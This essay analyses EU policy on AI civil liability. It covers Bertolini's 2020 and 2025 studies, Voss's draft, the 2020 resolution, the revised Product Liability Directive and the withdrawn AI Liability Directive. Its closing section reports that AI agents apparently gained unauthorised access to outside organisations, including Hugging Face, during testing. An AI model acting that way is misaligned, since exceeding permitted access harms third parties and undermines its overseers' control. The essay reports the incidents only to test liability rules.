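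Few people need such hands, so the producer might not find affordable insurance. Bertolini thought devices like these might deserve favourable liability rules because they help people with disabilities. A fund with capped payments would fit his approach, though it might not fully compensate a badly injured driver.

### His quarrel with the Commission's experts

The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies, which reported in November 2019, had looked at many of the same problems. Like the group, Bertolini wanted to abolish the development-risk defence and make producers responsible for updates. He disagreed with the group about how to decide who is strictly liable and how to help victims prove their case.

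The group wanted operators to be strictly liable for technologies that are used in non-private places and may typically cause significant harm, with significance judged by the harm's likely frequency and severity. Vehicles, drones and delivery robots would qualify, but surgical robots and smart home appliances generally would not. Bertolini replied that nobody has the data to calculate such risks for new products, so legislators would call a technology high-risk whenever they wanted to regulate it. He also found the restriction to non-private places arbitrary, because a household device can injure someone as badly as a cleaning robot in the street. He added that victims of small accidents need strict liability more than victims of very serious harm, who already have good reason to sue.

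The group's defenders can answer that legislators made car owners and nuclear operators strictly liable without exact figures, and that several member states have general rules for dangerous activities. A bystander in the street also has no contract with the operator and no workplace insurance, and Bertolini accepted that the lack of other compensation is a good reason to intervene. His own method requires a similar judgement about which technologies raise serious enough concerns, and he accepted a category of high-risk systems in his 2025 study.

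The group also proposed that producers should build logs into their machines where this was appropriate and proportionate. If a victim could not get the data, the court would presume whatever the missing data might have proved. Bertolini objected that a firm could avoid the presumption by handing over an enormous file that the victim could not afford to analyse. This is a good argument against relying on logs alone, but his own approach needs logs too, because the party that pays the victim has to find out who caused the accident before it can recover the money.

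Third, Bertolini criticized the group for relying on rules of evidence. In some cases the group would have made the producer prove that its product was not defective, but only after the victim had shown that the product caused the harm, which is often the hardest part. On causation, the group only listed factors that might justify easing the burden of proof, because it did not want to interfere with national procedure. Bertolini expected courts in different countries to apply such guidance differently, and preferred uniform EU rules on who is liable. However, strict liability still requires proof of causation. Rules of evidence can also help the victims of machines that legislators have not yet considered.

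The main drawback of Bertolini's plan is that each class of technology needs its own law. He conceded that this would demand more of policymakers, and suggested that an agency or a panel of experts might watch new technologies for them. He also wanted a reformed Product Liability Directive to cover technologies without their own law. But each new law would take years, and lawyers could argue about the borders between classes just as they argue about the meaning of AI. The delivery robot that broke the pedestrian's wrist is not a car, a drone, an industrial robot or a medical device. The expert group would have made its operator strictly liable at once, whereas under Bertolini's plan the pedestrian would have to rely on general rules until legislators dealt with delivery robots.

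### Voss's draft and the resolution

While Bertolini was writing, JURI was discussing a general law on AI liability. Axel Voss presented his text on 27 April 2020, and the European Parliament draft is dated 4 May, about two months before Bertolini finished. Voss cited Nevejans's study and the expert group's report. Bertolini thought the draft was too preliminary to analyse in detail but made several general criticisms of its approach.

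Voss wanted to regulate the "deployer", the person who decides to use an AI system, controls its risk and benefits from it. Deployers of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for harm, except when it resulted from events beyond anyone's control, and would have to carry insurance. The high-risk systems, listed in an annex, were drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous cleaning devices for public places. The Commission would review the list every six months.

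For every other system, the court would presume that the deployer was at fault. The deployer could avoid liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the available updates. If the annex did not cover the delivery robot, a courier company that had done all this would owe the pedestrian nothing, even if nobody could explain why the robot swerved.

Voss and Bertolini both wanted uniform EU rules, preferably in a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Both based strict liability on control of the risk and let the party that had paid the victim recover from others, though Voss would allow this only after the victim had been paid in full. Both expected reliable compensation to make people more willing to use AI. *AI and Civil Liability* describes innovation and confidence in the technology as aims of the resolutions that the Parliament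 adopted that October.

Voss accepted that rules for each sector were preferable in principle, but thought a common framework was necessary to give people equal protection across the EU. Bertolini replied that even if drones and driverless cars were equally dangerous, the same party should not necessarily pay for both. He also warned that in a hospital a general term such as "operator" might mean the doctor, whom he wanted to protect. Voss's term "deployer" carries the same risk. Surgery was one of Voss's examples of a use that would not normally count as high-risk, since the patient has usually consented, so a doctor who qualified as the deployer would be presumed to be at fault.

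Voss capped compensation from a single operation of a high-risk system at €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property damage, and excluded non-material harm. Bertolini thought caps should vary with the technology, and that excluding whole categories of damage might conflict with national constitutions. Voss also rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme, whereas Bertolini was willing to consider public money if the insurance market failed.

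Several deployers of the same system would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could claim the full amount from any of them. Bertolini warned that a broad definition of deployer would leave victims unsure whom to sue and make several firms insure against the same accident. His point about insurance is stronger, because under joint liability the victim only has to find one deployer and does not have to work out how much each contributed.

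The resolution of 20 October 2020 kept strict liability for high-risk systems, a presumption of fault for the rest, compulsory insurance and joint liability. It also replaced the deployer with an "operator", who could be front-end or back-end. In the pedestrian's case, the courier company would be the front-end operator, and a firm that kept updating and supporting the robot's software could be the back-end operator. Voss had wanted to treat back-end operators like producers. By including them, the Parliament increased the number of possible defendants three months after Bertolini had recommended only one. The expert group had already distinguished the two kinds of operator, so on this point the Parliament moved closer to the group than to Bertolini, its own committee's adviser.

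Voss called any discussion of legal personality "obsolete" and the Parliament rejected the idea, but Bertolini wanted to keep it available for some future systems.

Where the Parliament and Bertolini agreed, the idea was usually in Voss's draft before the study existed. Some amendments also predate the study. Parltrack records one from 28 May 2020 that called on the Commission to update the Product Liability Directive, not just assess whether it needed updating. Bertolini did not recommend reforming the directive until July, so he cannot have been the source.

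## The 2025 study and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In October 2020 the Parliament asked for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. The Commission replied on 28 September 2022 with two proposals, neither of which imposed such liability. The Parliament and the Council adopted one of them, a revision of the Product Liability Directive, in 2024. The other, the AI Liability Directive, kept fault-based liability and tried to make fault easier to prove. JURI was still working on this proposal in February 2025, when the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. Bertolini's second study, published on 24 July 2025, therefore examined a proposal that the Commission already planned to withdraw.

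### What the two directives do for victims

The AI Liability Directive would have worked alongside national fault-based rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Commission wanted people harmed by AI systems to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

A victim who suspected that a high-risk system had caused the harm could have asked a court to order the provider or deployer to disclose evidence about it. The provider is the firm that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it professionally. The victim would first have had to present a plausible claim and show that they had tried to get the evidence from the defendant. If the defendant ignored the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, but the defendant could have rebutted this presumption.

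The directive would also have made causation easier to prove. In a fault claim over AI, the victim has to show that the defendant's carelessness led to the system's output and that the output injured her. The directive would have let the court presume the first link if the victim proved the carelessness, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output injured her. For a high-risk system, carelessness would generally have meant breaching certain duties in the AI Act, such as the provider's duty to use suitable training data or the deployer's duty to follow the instructions.

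Like its predecessor, the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, when it starts to apply. As Bertolini explains, judges deciding whether a product is defective must now consider whether it can keep learning after sale and how it interacts with other products. A manufacturer that still controls a product, for instance through updates, can no longer escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold. Importers and some online platforms can also be liable. The directive also removes the €500 threshold for property damage.

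Courts can order disclosure under this directive too, and its presumptions are stronger. A court presumes a defect if the maker withholds evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows they are likely.

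The reform still excludes damage to the defective product itself. Bertolini illustrates the effect with a 2016 Italian case about a camper van that caught fire. The van had cost more than €70,000, but the court would consider compensation only for the belongings inside it.

JURI asked EPRS for its own assessment of the AI Liability Directive. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker completed it, under the title *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, in September 2024. He criticized the Commission for overlooking policy options and abridging its analysis of costs and benefits, particularly those of strict liability. He wanted the directive to cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software. He also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended moving to a regulation on software liability. Bertolini later argued for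 a narrower scope.

### From liability first to compliance first

Bertolini opens his 2025 study with what he calls a "great reversal". From 2017 to 2020, EU institutions planned binding liability rules and left matters such as transparency and human oversight to voluntary guidelines. This changed after Ursula von der Leyen became Commission President in December 2019. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, turned those matters into binding requirements that firms must meet before they may market a high-risk system. The Act contains no rules on compensation, and the Commission left liability rules for later.

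He doubts that this helped business. He cites estimates that complying with the AI Act costs a company €400,000 on average at the start and €20,000 to €100,000 a year afterwards. He argues that liability rules cannot by definition increase costs, because a company pays only for damage it causes. This may be true for society as a whole, but strict liability would raise the company's own costs, because it would pay for losses that victims now bear. The reversal was also less complete than he suggests, since the Parliament and the Council adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in the same year as the AI Act.

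Bertolini also accuses the Commission of ignoring its experts, whose agreement on strict liability he calls "absolute". But in his comparison of six expert reports, only four favour strict liability, and one of those is his own 2020 study. The other two did not address the question, and one of them saw no need for reform.

The summary of the first chapter wrongly lists as a key finding that the expert groups advising the Commission in 2019 proposed "electronic personhood for AI". The group on new technologies found no need for it, as Bertolini reported in 2020. On page 28 of the new study, he correctly attributes the proposal to the Parliament and cites the group's report to show that policymakers soon dismissed the idea of machines as subjects with rights of their own.

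### The faults he finds in both directives

Bertolini does not expect the revised Product Liability Directive to become the main source of compensation for harm from AI. Courts in 25 member states heard only 798 cases under the old directive between 2000 and 2016, and he thinks the new procedures will make lawsuits more expensive, partly because firms could overwhelm victims with documents, as he had warned in 2020. He also objects to leaving so much to judges' discretion. One court might presume both defect and causation, which would come close to automatic liability, while another might refuse on the same facts. Firms could then neither predict their costs nor insure against them easily.

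Bertolini adds that a defect still means a lack of safety, not poor performance. A scanner that gives a patient an electric shock is defective, but he thinks a program that misses a lesion on the scan merely performs badly. This distinction seems too sharp. Patients rely on diagnostic software for their safety, so a judge could reasonably decide that a program that misses obvious lesions is unsafe. Bertolini accepts that courts might do this but considers it a forced reading.

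His main criticism of the AI Liability Directive is that victims would have to prove the hardest part of their case before they got any help. Suppose a partly automated car leaves the road and hits a parked vehicle. Courts could treat either the whole car or only its automated driving function as the AI system. If the whole car counts, the owner of the parked vehicle can easily show that the system caused the damage. If only the driving function counts, the owner must first establish whether the software or the driver was to blame.

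The proposal also fitted poorly with some national laws. In a malpractice case, a judge typically asks what knowledge and care the patient could expect of that particular doctor. Under the directive, the judge might instead have asked whether the doctor had followed the software's instructions, so doctors who used AI would have faced a different test from those who did not. Bertolini expected courts to avoid such results by not applying the directive. He makes a good case that it would have helped few people, but his case that it would have harmed them is weaker, because it set only minimum standards and victims could still have used more favourable national rules.

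### One operator, or two

Bertolini proposes replacing liability based on fault or defect with strict liability for a single operator of each high-risk system. The operator would generally be the last business in contact with the victim among those that controlled the system and used it to provide a product or service. Only force majeure, an event beyond anyone's control, would excuse the operator, though legislators might add an exception for a totally reckless victim. An operator that had compensated victims could combine many small claims about the same fault into one lawsuit to recover the money from a supplier.

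Bertolini uses a textbook case to explain why he still objects to the 2020 resolution's joint liability of operators. Two hunters fire at once and one bullet kills a third man. A court can hold both liable because both did the same dangerous thing. AI cases, he argues, are more often like one in which nobody knows whether the man died from a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch. Joint liability does not help if some of the defendants may have no responsibility. Legislators could avoid the problem by making everyone who counts as an operator liable, but this would lead to the duplicate insurance he warned about in 2020.

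He now opposes any cap on compensation. The resolution had set caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm.

His proposal is more complicated than the term "single operator" implies. To match the AI Act, he would accept replacing the operator with the provider and the deployer. He would prefer both to be liable, and suggests that joint liability could give victims extra protection. He thinks the facts would show which of them the victim was dealing with, but that is doubtful when a business uses a machine that carries its manufacturer's name.

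The change also affects doctors, whom Bertolini wanted to shield from direct liability in 2020. The new study treats doctors who use diagnostic software in private practice as deployers. If the software is high-risk, they would be strictly liable unless the law exempted them.

### Why he now accepts the high-risk category

In 2020 Bertolini argued that legislators had no data with which to measure the risk of new products, and his view has changed little. In section 4.2.2 of the 2025 study, he still prefers separate rules for each class of application. He expects lawmakers eventually to return to regulating medicine, traffic and finance, taking account of AI in each.

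Bertolini accepts the high-risk category in section 4.2.3 because the AI Act already uses it. A liability law with different categories would be hard to coordinate with the Act, and limiting the law to high-risk systems would exempt harmless ones. He still thinks the list reflects political choices rather than measured danger. Two similar factory robots might be classified differently, so that one injured worker could use the strict rule and another could not.

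He therefore sets two conditions. An authority should certify whether a system is high-risk, because the AI Act lets providers document their own view that it is not, and courts might disagree with them. Legislators should not create a second liability regime for all other systems, because the term "AI" is so broad. Limiting the new rules to high-risk systems makes the law clearer, but it excludes many of the small claims that worried him in 2020. The family whose air conditioning ran at full power while they were on holiday, for example, would probably have to rely on existing law.

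### An invented accident under the four options

Bertolini compares four options: withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, adopting it unchanged, turning it into a fault rule for high-risk systems, and turning it into a strict liability rule for them. The following accident is hypothetical. In 2028 a hospital uses a pump, first marketed in 2027, whose AI system adjusts the dose of a sedative to the patient's breathing. A patient receives too much and suffers lasting harm. The pump may have misread a sensor, or a nurse may have ignored a correct alarm. For this example, the pump counts as high-risk.

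| Option | What the patient must prove | How the defendant can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Withdrawal | Usually carelessness, harm and causation under national law; or defect, harm and causation under product liability, with the new presumptions | Disprove her case or use a product liability defence |
| 2. Proposal unchanged | As under option 1, but if she proves that someone broke an AI Act duty, that this probably influenced the pump, and that the pump's output harmed her, the court presumes the remaining link | As under option 1, or disprove the presumption |
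| 3. Fault rule | Harm, and that the pump's operation caused it | Prove that it met its duties, or force majeure |
| 4. Strict liability | Harm, and that the pump's operation caused it | Force majeure, or perhaps the patient's own recklessness |

Under the first two options, the patient may lose a fault claim if nobody can tell whether the pump or the nurse was to blame. A product liability claim might have a better chance if the court regards the overdose as an obvious malfunction. The third option requires the hospital and the manufacturer to show that they did what the law required, but if both succeed, she gets no compensation. Under the fourth, the hospital pays and can then claim against the manufacturer.

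Even then she must show that the sedative, rather than her illness, caused the harm. Bertolini writes that strict liability would make litigation "almost entirely superfluous", which is too optimistic for cases like this.

He ranks strict liability first and the fault rule second, as an acceptable compromise. He puts the unchanged proposal last, below withdrawal. Either of these last two options would leave most cases to differing national laws, but the unchanged proposal would also add complicated procedures and make governments less willing to consider a better EU law later.

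The ranking of these last two is debatable. Under the proposal, the Commission would have carried out a review after about five years and considered strict liability for operators. Bertolini also predicts that withdrawal would take the subject off the EU agenda for a long time, while countries developed rules they would not want to give up. He points to Germany's 2021 law on automated driving as an early example. If he is right, withdrawal would hardly make a better law more likely.

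### The case against a new directive

Opponents thought existing law was enough, at least for now. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports their arguments at a meeting of the Internal Market Committee on 28 January 2025. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish Conservative who was drafting the committee's opinion, said that new legislation would harm business and that the EU should first see the full effect of the revised Product Liability Directive. Svenja Hahn, a German Liberal, said there was "no known case" that current law would not cover. Jorge Martín Frías, of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, blamed Europe's lack of innovation on its tendency to regulate. In May the committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and asked JURI to propose rejecting it.

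Bertolini agrees with Hahn that the law has no gap, but he is concerned about the cost of suing and differences between national courts. Złotowski's argument is harder to answer because the revised directive did not yet apply. Bertolini predicts that the revised directive will fail, but he relies largely on experience with the old one, which lacked the new rules on disclosure and presumptions.

Axel Voss, again JURI's rapporteur, defended the proposal as a way to bring together 27 different national liability laws, but he said he would consider dropping it if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states.

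The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because national governments were unlikely to agree on it. Bertolini suspects that they objected to its interference with national concepts of fault and causation, and he expects a narrower special rule to meet less resistance. That expectation is uncertain, because a strict liability regulation would replace national rules within its scope instead of adjusting how courts apply them. Three of the six EU policy statements he reviews support strict liability, but all six come from the Commission or the Parliament, not from the governments that would have to agree.

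### The withdrawal and the debate of October 2026

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December, JURI voted against the Parliament challenging the decision in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The Commission had said that it might consider other approaches.

AI liability came up again a year later because of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained access to outside organisations during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies one of the victims as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lawmakers called for the directive to be revived, a call that Soares links to written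 question E-10-2026-003743.

The Parliament debated AI governance on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm, as the maker of an exploding phone charger would be. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules and that Europe needed less regulation. Stanciuc points out that Kokalari had helped negotiate the changes that delayed a core part of the Act. But Voss, also from the centre-right, called for an international inspection regime that included liability requirements.

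Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. In an interview shortly before, Soares reports, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped to negotiate the AI Act, had already argued that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone.

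The agent incidents are hard cases for most of these plans. A company that an agent hacks during a test cannot claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which compensates only individuals and covers only products on the market. Bertolini's strict rule might not help either, because a general-purpose agent is not automatically high-risk and its developer may not yet have put it on the market or into service. The withdrawn directive covered business victims and AI systems outside the high-risk category, so it might have made such a claim easier, though the company would still have had to prove carelessness. Van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.
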